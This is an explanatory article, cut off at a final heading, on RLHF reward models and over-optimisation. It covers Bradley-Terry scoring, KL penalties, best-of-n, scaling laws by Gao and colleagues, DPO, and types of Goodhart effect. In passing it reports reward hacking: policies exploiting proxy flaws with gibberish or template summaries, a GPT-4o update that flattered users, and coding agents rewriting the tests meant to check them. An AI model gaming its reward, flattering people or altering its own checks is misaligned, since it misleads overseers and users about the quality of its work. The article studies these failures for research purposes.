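# Reward-model over-optimisation and the problem of rewarding intermediate reasoning steps

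## How a reward is learned from human preferences and then optimised

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Human raters compare answers, a second model learns to score answers in line with their choices, and the language model then trains to earn high scores. The method suits goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness or a pleasant tone. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as now one component of post-training, the longer process that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

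The reward model is the weak point, because its score is only a proxy for what people want. When training pushes the score up far enough, the answers stop improving and start to get worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation. Long chains of reasoning, as in mathematics, add another difficulty, because a single score for a whole solution does not show which step went wrong. Scoring every step would help locate the error, but someone has to decide what a step is worth and pay for the labels, and training can inflate each of the extra scores too.

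### Demonstrations, then comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses. A model that has only been pretrained on internet text makes a poor assistant because it continues a question instead of answering it. Lambert gives the example of a large base model that had to complete a sentence about the president of the United States in 2006. It produced the right name, then continued with fragments of web text, including a passage on plant breeders' rights.

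The first fix is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model is trained to reproduce them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, with about 40 contractors and some 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model also serves as the reference policy, the fixed starting point for measuring how far the policy moves in later stages.

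Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give three reasons for collecting comparisons between answers instead of more written answers. Good demonstrations are expensive, qualities such as politeness or creativity have no single correct answer to copy, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In their running example, a user asks for the name of South Africa's president. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source, and the user prefers that answer.

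For each of about 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues had a labeller rank between four and nine responses. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The labels are noisy, since two labellers agreed on which response was better only about 73% of the time.

### Turning comparisons into a score

The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer, which returns a single number in place of next-token probabilities. Call that number r(x, y), the reward for response y to prompt x. To train it on comparisons, researchers need a rule that links two scores to the chance that a person prefers one response to the other. Most use the Bradley-Terry model:

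P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all comparisons, the average of

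loss = −ln σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

For the South African pair, an early version of the reward model might score the Ramaphosa answer 0.2 and the Zuma answer 1.2. The difference is −1, so the model gives the user's actual choice a probability of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. After some training, the scores might be 1.5 and −0.5. The difference is now 2, the probability 0.88 and the loss 0.13. The size of the loss gradient with respect to each score, which equals one minus the probability, has dropped from 0.73 to 0.12. Training therefore adjusts the scores most for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

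The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the result unchanged, which is why Liu and colleagues stress that comparison data can identify only relative rewards. A single score therefore has no meaning by itself. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) interprets the difference between two scores as the log odds that a person will prefer the higher-scoring response, so a lead of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting their scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

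They also tested whether the reward model had merely learned the quirks of particular labellers. They split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data. Both figures are close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another, so by this test the reward model did about as well as one could expect.

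### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The simplest way to use the score is best-of-n sampling: draw n responses to a prompt, score them all and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. This leaves the policy unchanged, but each answer requires n times as much generation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used values of n up to 60,000 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make tokens from high-scoring responses more probable and tokens from low-scoring ones less probable. This repeats over many thousands of prompts (Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000, without human labels). In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, each token counts as a separate action but the reward arrives only once the summary is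 complete, so the algorithm has to estimate how much each token contributed to the reward.

The standard algorithm in early RLHF was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It computes the ratio of each action's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that generated the data. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a clipped objective, which discourages large changes in a single update by removing the incentive to move this ratio outside a narrow band around 1. PPO also trains a value model, a second network that estimates the expected reward from a partly written response. The algorithm uses this estimate as a baseline, so a response becomes more likely if its reward is higher than expected, not merely if its reward is positive.

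Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and calculates the baseline from their scores, which saves much of the computation. The version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) keeps PPO's clipping and adds a penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

That penalty serves a different purpose from clipping. Clipping limits how far each update can move the policy from its previous version, but many small updates can still move it far from where it started.

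### Measuring and penalising distance

The usual measure of the total distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In plain words: draw responses from the current policy, ask how many times more probable each one is under that policy than under the reference policy, take the logarithm, and average. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the reference policy,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over y drawn from π, of [ln π(y | x) − ln π₀(y | x)]

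The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the reference policy splits evenly between two responses and training shifts the split to 90–10, the divergence is 0.37 nats. It is not strictly a distance, because swapping the two policies gives a different number. The order matters in practice, and in the order shown here the divergence is large when the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy would almost never give.

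For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues calculate the KL divergence from the initial policy with an exact expression, ln n − (n − 1)/n, instead of estimating it. The divergence is 1.8 nats for 16 samples, about 6 for 1,000, and only about 10 for 60,000.

In reinforcement learning the divergence goes into the objective as a cost:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The coefficient β controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference policy. In practice, the trainer subtracts β times the log-ratio from each response's reward. A response that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy has a log-ratio of 2.3, so at β = 0.1 its reward falls by 0.23. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model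 saw in training. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use this penalty in 2026.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

optimal π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy takes each response's probability under the reference policy, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and divides by Z(x), a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) means summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive, so PPO and GRPO approach the optimum by trial and adjustment. (Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula to train the policy on the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model.)

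An invented example with three possible responses shows the effect the exponential can have. The third response is gibberish that the reward model scores far too high.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Optimal probability, β = 1 | Optimal probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | about 90% | 0 | 54.2% | 0.2% |
| Better answer | about 10% | 2 | 44.5% | 1.1% |
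| Gibberish | one in a million | 10 | 1.3% | 98.7% |

At β = 1 the arrangement works much as intended. The probability of the better answer rises from 10% to 44.5%, and gibberish is rare. At β = 0.5, the policy produces gibberish almost every time. The gibberish's tiny starting probability keeps it rare only until exp(reward/β) passes a million, which happens when the reward exceeds about 14 times β.

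### Over-optimisation, overfitting and Goodhart's law

*Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) reports a result very similar to the third row. In early runs, PPO led the policy to produce empty lines, random characters and words with their endings missing, while the reward and KL divergence both spiked.

Over-optimisation differs from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on fresh examples of the same task. In over-optimisation, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies his book, the policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, even on unseen prompts, but the proxy no longer matches what users want. He calls this a measurement problem rather than a generalisation problem. That is right about the policy but perhaps slightly too simple about the reward model, which does fail to generalise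 in cases the usual test doesn't cover.

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out comparisons, like the 69.6% above. Those comparisons pair ordinary responses, and in the InstructGPT work most came from the supervised models, before any reinforcement learning. A reward model can rank such pairs well and still give absurd scores to text that no labeller ever saw. That flaw does no harm on a random sample of normal responses, but training raises the probability of whichever responses score highest, including any with mistakenly high scores.

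The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a study of British monetary policy, he remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is a later paraphrase. Gao and colleagues similarly define over-optimisation as optimising a learned proxy so hard that the true objective suffers. In their experiments, true quality, as measured by a larger reward model, first rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a narrower definition that covers only the stretch where more proxy reward means strictly less true reward. A related term, reward hacking, means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in it rather than by doing the task well, as with the Icelandic blank lines.

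The symptoms can be much less obvious than blank lines. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that endorsed nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it within days. Lambert traces the fault to a reward built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which outweighed the other rewards in training. The update had done well on offline benchmarks, and users in trials had preferred it. Some expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery.

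### Rewarding the answer or the steps

So far each response has received a single score. Consider now a small problem. Anna buys three boxes of four eggs and breaks two eggs; how many whole eggs does she have? A correct solution has two steps, 3 × 4 = 12 and 12 − 2 = 10. Here are two faulty ones:

- 3 × 4 = 12, then 12 − 2 = 9. Answer: 9.
- 3 × 4 = 13, then 13 − 2 = 10. Answer: 10.

An outcome reward depends on the final answer or on the response as a whole. For arithmetic, a program can compute it by comparing the answer with a known one. This makes it a verifiable reward, with no learned model to exploit. It gives the first solution 0, although half the work is sound, and the second solution 1, although both lines are wrong, because the errors cancel. A process reward is given for each step. The first solution would earn credit for its opening line but not its second, and the second solution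 would earn nothing. Process rewards therefore help with credit assignment, the task of working out which steps caused a success or failure.

Where no program can check the work, a learned model can supply either kind of reward. An outcome reward model, in Lambert's account, estimates at each token how likely the solution is to end in a correct answer. In training, every token in a solution carries the same label, right or wrong according to the final answer, so the eggs solution with two cancelling errors would be labelled correct throughout. A process reward model (PRM) needs a separate label for each step, commonly −1 for incorrect, 0 for neutral and 1 for correct, and it scores each step at its end. Lambert adds that these labels record whether a step is correct, which does not necessarily show whether the solution is heading towards the answer.

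## Measuring how far a reward model can be optimised

Researchers have mostly measured over-optimisation using a single score for each whole response. They want to know how far a policy can move from the reference policy before true quality peaks, and what shifts the peak.

### What human judges saw

The most direct evidence from human judgements comes from Stiennon and colleagues' work on summarisation. They used PPO to train a series of policies against an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, varying the KL coefficient to change how strongly each policy was optimised. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with the summaries the posters had written themselves.

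Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, human preference fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference.

A policy trained until it was 250 nats away from the supervised model wrote its summaries to a template that the reward model scored highly, whatever the post was about. One post came from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ended with a plea, partly in swear words, to change a policy that the post never mentioned. Its summary of a post about a colleague who watched Netflix all day had the same misspelt "stubbornly postponees" and almost the same ending. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the summaries still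 keep the rough gist of the posts.

Some flaws in the reward models showed up without any optimisation. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored a summary higher with a pointless "What should I do?" added to the end about two-thirds of the time. A model five times larger did so about a quarter of the time.

Over-optimisation can also occur when the reward isn't learned. Stiennon and colleagues also optimised ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner than with their reward models, and at a much lower level.

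The main policies in their work moved only 14 and 18 nats, so 250 is an extreme case. The human curve also covers only one task and one early reward model, which is too little to show how the peak depends on the reward model's size or training data.

### A larger model in place of the judges

Human labels are expensive here because neighbouring policies differ only slightly in quality, so each point on the curve needs many comparisons, and fitting a formula needs many points. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human labellers with a fixed reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They call its score the gold reward and treat it as true quality.

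1. A policy, fine-tuned on the InstructGPT demonstrations, generates pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold model labels 100,000 pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing.
3. They train proxy reward models on the rest, ranging in size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimise against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n or by PPO, and record both the proxy reward and the gold reward along the way.
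5. They shift the scores so that the initial policy averages zero, scale the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1, and plot the results against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy.

Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of most PPO runs, because the gap between proxy and gold reward was larger with it.

We take the square root in d because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy. If the reference policy splits evenly between two responses, moving to 60–40 gives a KL divergence of 0.02 nats and moving to 70–30 gives 0.08, four times as much for twice the shift. The square root makes d about twice as large for the second move, as one would expect of a distance.

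One riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how the two scores change as the proxy chooses from more samples. With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. The gold score swings like this on a single question, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also makes errors, since it scored the pothole above the sponge, which is the right answer. The experiment therefore measures only agreement with the gold model.

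### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward R follows one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data separately for each method and each proxy. This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient β in the training objective. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards.

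The peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). The whole gain is gone at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times the KL divergence. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but by the formula that is where the maximum lies, not how high it is.)

For the invented values α = 0.6 and β = 0.12, the gold reward peaks at 0.75 when d = 2.5 (6.25 nats). It returns to zero at 25 nats.

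For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d. It reaches zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the curve peaks at a height of βd. The coefficients from the best-of-n illustration can't be reused here because they would put the peak at nearly 3,000 nats. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, also invented, the peak is at d = 7.4, a KL divergence of about 55 nats, and its height is about 1.5.

The position of this peak is very sensitive to the ratio α/β, which appears inside an exponential. Lowering β by 10%, to 0.18, moves the peak from 55 nats to 106. The same change in the best-of-n example moves it only from 6.25 nats to 7.7. Predictions of the peak made by fitting the reinforcement learning curve to the early part of a run are therefore likely to have large errors.

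Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying different shapes on their data, not by deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinitely steep slope at d = 0, and they think it probably fails close to the origin. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) makes the slope at d = 0 finite but gave much worse predictions at larger distances, and a power law needed a third coefficient.

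The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, the gold reward followed the predicted curve. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which is the only one of the two scores that a developer can observe in ordinary training.

### The price of a nat

The KL divergence of best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, can be derived from the ranks of responses. A response's rank u, between 0 and 1, is the share of the reference policy's responses that score below it. For a single random response, every value of u is equally likely, so the probability density is 1. For the best of n, the density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response with rank u by this factor. The KL divergence is the average of the factor's logarithm, ln n + (n − 1) ln u, over the responses that best-of-n selects.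 For those responses ln u averages −1/n, which gives ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The table evaluates it for three values of n and adds the gold reward from the invented best-of-n example.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward (α = 0.6, β = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 | 1.35 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.909 | 2.43 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 11.002 − 1.000 = 10.002 | 3.16 | 0.70 |

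The derivation assumes that no two samples tie. If a prompt has one overwhelmingly likely answer, nearly all 16 draws will be that answer and picking the best of them changes almost nothing, but the formula still gives 1.8 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) therefore treats the formula as an upper bound. For long free-form responses, which rarely repeat, the formula should be close to the true value.

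In the example, the gain peaks at about 1,400 samples, and increasing the number to 60,000 reduces it by only 7%. The gain would disappear at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. Best-of-n is hard to over-optimise by accident because each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The 1.3-billion-parameter summarisation policy had a KL divergence of 18 nats, which best-of-n would need about 180 million samples to match.

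In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak score and to decline from it. They conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. A policy can increase its KL divergence without affecting either reward, for example by coming to favour one of two synonyms, while a small change in the right place can alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL divergence.

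When they plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, the curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward for the same gold reward, but later reached a higher peak. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers judged PPO and best-of-n summaries to be of similar quality at equal average reward, although the PPO policy had moved further. A safe limit in nats for one method therefore can't be applied to the other.

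### Larger reward models, more labels, larger policies

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of the proxy's size by keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. Larger proxies withstood more optimisation. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of α worked for every size, while β fell as the proxies grew. According to the formula, a lower β means that the peak is higher and comes after more optimisation. The trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold reward for a proxy of a given size.

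More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though the coefficients varied less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. New comparisons helped more than repeated passes over the same ones. A reward model that guesses has a loss of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684 with no change in gold reward. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655 and substantially improved the gold reward.

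Larger proxies did not need noticeably less data to pass this threshold, which surprised the researchers because it contradicted other results inside OpenAI. They also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, but the results supported this only weakly.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The larger policy therefore did not seem to find the proxy's flaws sooner, though two policy sizes are thin evidence for a general rule. Gao and colleagues add that none of their policies could manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their curves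 might not hold for one that could.

The main limitation is that the experiment uses a gold model in place of human judges. It measures the mismatch between a proxy and its labels, but not between the labels and what people want, as when a labeller picks an answer that merely looks right. The gold and proxy models also share the GPT-3 architecture and much of their training, so they may share blind spots. A policy that exploited a shared blind spot would raise both scores and appear to have improved. The curves therefore probably show less over-optimisation than human judges would find.

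### How many comparisons a KL budget needs

Gao and colleagues could say that more comparisons help, but not by what rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. For M comparisons and a budget of K nats, they argue, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities, the number of comparisons or the budget, sets the limit, so increasing the other adds little.

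The proof covers an idealised case. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a random fraction p of the responses is relevant to each prompt. The policy's only information about the rewards comes from the comparisons. Two separate arguments then give upper bounds on the gain.

If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy that moves K nats away from a choice made without knowledge of the rewards can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K).

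The number of responses compared sets the other cap on the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The policy has no information about the rest, so it can at most pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of N normal draws grows only as σ√(2 ln N), so the gain can't exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and his co-authors also show how to come close to the caps. Their scheme compares every pair among about √(2M) responses and chooses the highest-ranked one that is relevant and within the budget. The logarithm of this number of responses is about half that of 2M, so for large budgets and datasets the scheme comes within a factor of √2 of the cap.

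In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. The law also implies steeply diminishing returns from labelling. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling ln M, so someone who starts with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to provide the gold reward and to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n for many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached. Finally, they checked which function of M best described these peaks.

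For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. So more data brings slow, logarithmic gains. A curve in ln M fit this proxy almost as well, explaining 99.0%, and fit slightly better than √(ln M) when added noise flipped about a third of the labels. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, statistical tests favoured √(ln M).

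The near tie is expected because, once each curve has a free intercept and slope, the two shapes differ by at most about 4% of the total rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Another weakness of the design is that every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The gain may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons.

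The study used no human labels and trained no policy with reinforcement learning. In place of reinforcement learning, the researchers reweighted the 8,192 responses by the exponential of their proxy reward, which approximates the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. The results closely matched those for best-of-n, but reweighting cannot add responses that the reference policy did not write, whereas a policy in training can drift into text like the gymnastics summary. Aouad and his co-authors list human preferences and actual policy training among what to test next.

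The theorem also does not capture the eventual fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues' formulas describe. Its limit rises with K and then levels off at a value set by M. The proof uses an ideal proxy, equal to the expected gold reward given the comparisons. For every policy, expected gold reward then equals expected proxy reward, so optimising the proxy further cannot reduce expected gold reward. A trained reward model falls short of this ideal, and its errors must cause the decline.

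### The same hump without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They found it even though DPO trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, with no reward model to exploit, and the policy generates no new text during training.

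"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three raise the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, measured against the reference policy, but they differ in how far they encourage this gap to widen. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training always favours widening it further. SLiC's loss stops favouring a wider gap once the gap reaches a set margin. IPO penalises gaps on either side of the margin, so it narrows the gap if the policy overshoots.

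The experiments used 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 judged whether each model's summaries were better than those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a loose constraint often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost at once. IPO was the least affected, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimisation.

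Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted well when win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced the gold reward, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, did about equally well, and the best-of-n formula has that form. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but can't distinguish between the two formulas. Because the judge was again a model, this result doesn't add to the evidence from human raters.

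Length explains only part of the decline. Models trained with DPO tend to write increasingly long responses, but when Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length, over-optimisation remained and may have got worse. Among models of the same size, greater accuracy in ranking the preferred response higher also did not predict better quality, as measured by win rate.

Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is that the comparisons don't determine a single best policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy. One person preferred the first to the second, another preferred the second to the first, and nobody rated the third. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the first two, so a policy that gives each of them 50% minimises it. So does a policy that gives each of them the same tiny probability and puts nearly everything on the third.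 They then trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences of choices. Under all three methods, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences that were not in the data.

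## Why harder optimisation of a proxy lowers true quality

Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the fall in gold reward, but the curves do not explain why it happens. An inaccurate proxy does not necessarily cause such a fall. For example, a kitchen scale with small random errors can still be used to pick out heavier apples on average, however many are weighed. True quality declines only if the reward model's errors have some further property, and researchers have proposed several.

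### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which Goodhart's law can take effect.

| Kind | What happens | Example with a reward model | Can true quality fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise | A mediocre answer gets a lucky score | Not if the noise is normal and independent of quality |
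| Extremal | Optimisation reaches cases unlike those observed | The policy writes text that no labeller ever compared | Yes |
| Causal | Raising the proxy does not raise the goal | The policy pads its answers because good answers tend to be long | Only if the padding does harm |
| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends | The policy deliberately manipulates the scoring | Yes |

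The causal form of Goodhart's law applies when someone assumes that raising a measure correlated with quality will also raise quality. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which raises the metric without improving what the pupils have learned. Gao and colleagues give an example involving length. If informative answers tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to look much like noise in their curves.

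Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the adversarial kind with the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Recent systems have more scope for such strategies than the policies that Gao and colleagues trained. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check them. Such agents can raise their reward without finding any flaw in a learned score.

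### Independent noise reduces the gain

Suppose that the proxy reward U is the true reward T plus noise N, and that the noise is independent of the true reward. If both are normally distributed, the best prediction of T from U is a straight line with slope Cov(T, U)/Var(U). Independence makes the covariance equal to Var(T), so

average T, given U = u: mean(T) + (u − mean(U)) · Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(N)]

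When the true reward T and the noise N have equal variances, only half of any gain in proxy reward is, on average, a gain in true reward. If T and N each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the response with the highest proxy reward out of 16 has an average proxy reward of 2.50 and an average true reward of 1.25. Out of 1,000 responses, these averages rise to 4.58 and 2.29. The gap between proxy and true reward grows from 1.25 to 2.29, but the true reward keeps rising.

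The slope stays positive however large the noise is. Gao and colleagues prove a similar result, with a small correction term, for noise confined to a narrow range. They conclude that either a different kind of noise or a different mechanism must explain their falling curves.

Reinforcement learning leads to the same conclusion. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by exp(U/β), where U is the proxy reward and β is the KL coefficient. This factor equals exp(T/β) · exp(N/β), where T is the true reward and N is the noise. When the noise is independent of true reward, exp(N/β) favours good and bad responses equally, so the policy gains as much true reward as it would from a perfect proxy at the same β. The noise only increases the KL divergence. This holds for any noise distribution for which the average of exp(N/β) is finite.

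When the rewards are normally distributed, the true reward T rises linearly with d, the square root of the KL divergence. The increase is √2 · d · Var(T)/SD(U), where SD(U) is the standard deviation of the proxy U. Gao and colleagues' formulas also start with a linear term, αd, and they interpret the difference between its slope and the proxy reward's as the amount of regressional Goodhart. The β term that bends their curves downwards must have another cause.

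The usual remedy for regressional effects is to discount the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, calls these effects the easiest kind to beat and recommends Bayesian inference. If the noise is equally large for every response, though, the correction shrinks all the scores by the same factor. The corrected scores predict true quality more accurately, but their ranking is unchanged, so best-of-n still picks the same response.

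Real reward models do not fit the independence assumption well. The small model that usually preferred summaries with a pointless "What should I do?" made a systematic error that any policy could learn to exploit. Random noise on individual responses would be much harder to exploit, because a policy would have to memorise which responses the noise had scored too high.

### Responses outside the comparison data

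Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of the decline. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A noisy proxy is predictably unreliable within the range of its data, but its behaviour can change abruptly outside that range.

Liu and colleagues show why comparisons between responses don't fully determine a reward model. In the simplest case, a reward model represents each response as a list of numerical features, multiplies each feature by a learned weight, and adds up the results. The language model LLaMA 7B, for instance, supplies 4,096 features. Training uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so a feature that has the same value in both responses of every pair drops out of the loss. The data therefore don't constrain its weight, which depends on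 how the model was initialised and on details of training. If the weight happens to be positive, a policy can earn reward by increasing that feature.

A reward model can go wrong even on a feature that varies in the data. Suppose that an answer's true quality is 4L − L², where L is its length in hundreds of words, and that every answer in the comparisons has fewer than 100 words. Within that range, longer answers are always better, and the best-fitting straight line is about 3L + 0.17. A reward model using this line would rank every held-out pair correctly.

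| Length | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 1.7 | 1.75 |
| 100 words | 3.2 | 3 |
| 200 words | 6.2 | 4 |
| 400 words | 12.2 | 0 |
| 500 words | 15.2 | −5 |

The policy first improves, even somewhat beyond the range of the data, and then gets worse without limit. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because the proxy is too simple to capture the relationship between length and quality, even though that relationship never changes. They contrast it with a change in regime, where the relationship is different at extremes. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for.

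A reward model may underrate unfamiliar text as easily as overrate it. But training steers towards overrated text and away from underrated text, so a few overrated regions among a vast number of possible responses are enough for harder optimisation to lower true quality. Gao and colleagues interpret the smaller β coefficients of their larger reward models as greater robustness to this effect.

This explanation fits the gymnastics summaries, which were very different from anything in the comparisons. It is still partly an inference, because Gao and colleagues did not separate the regions where their proxies extrapolated from those where they were merely noisy.

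### A rare response that wins

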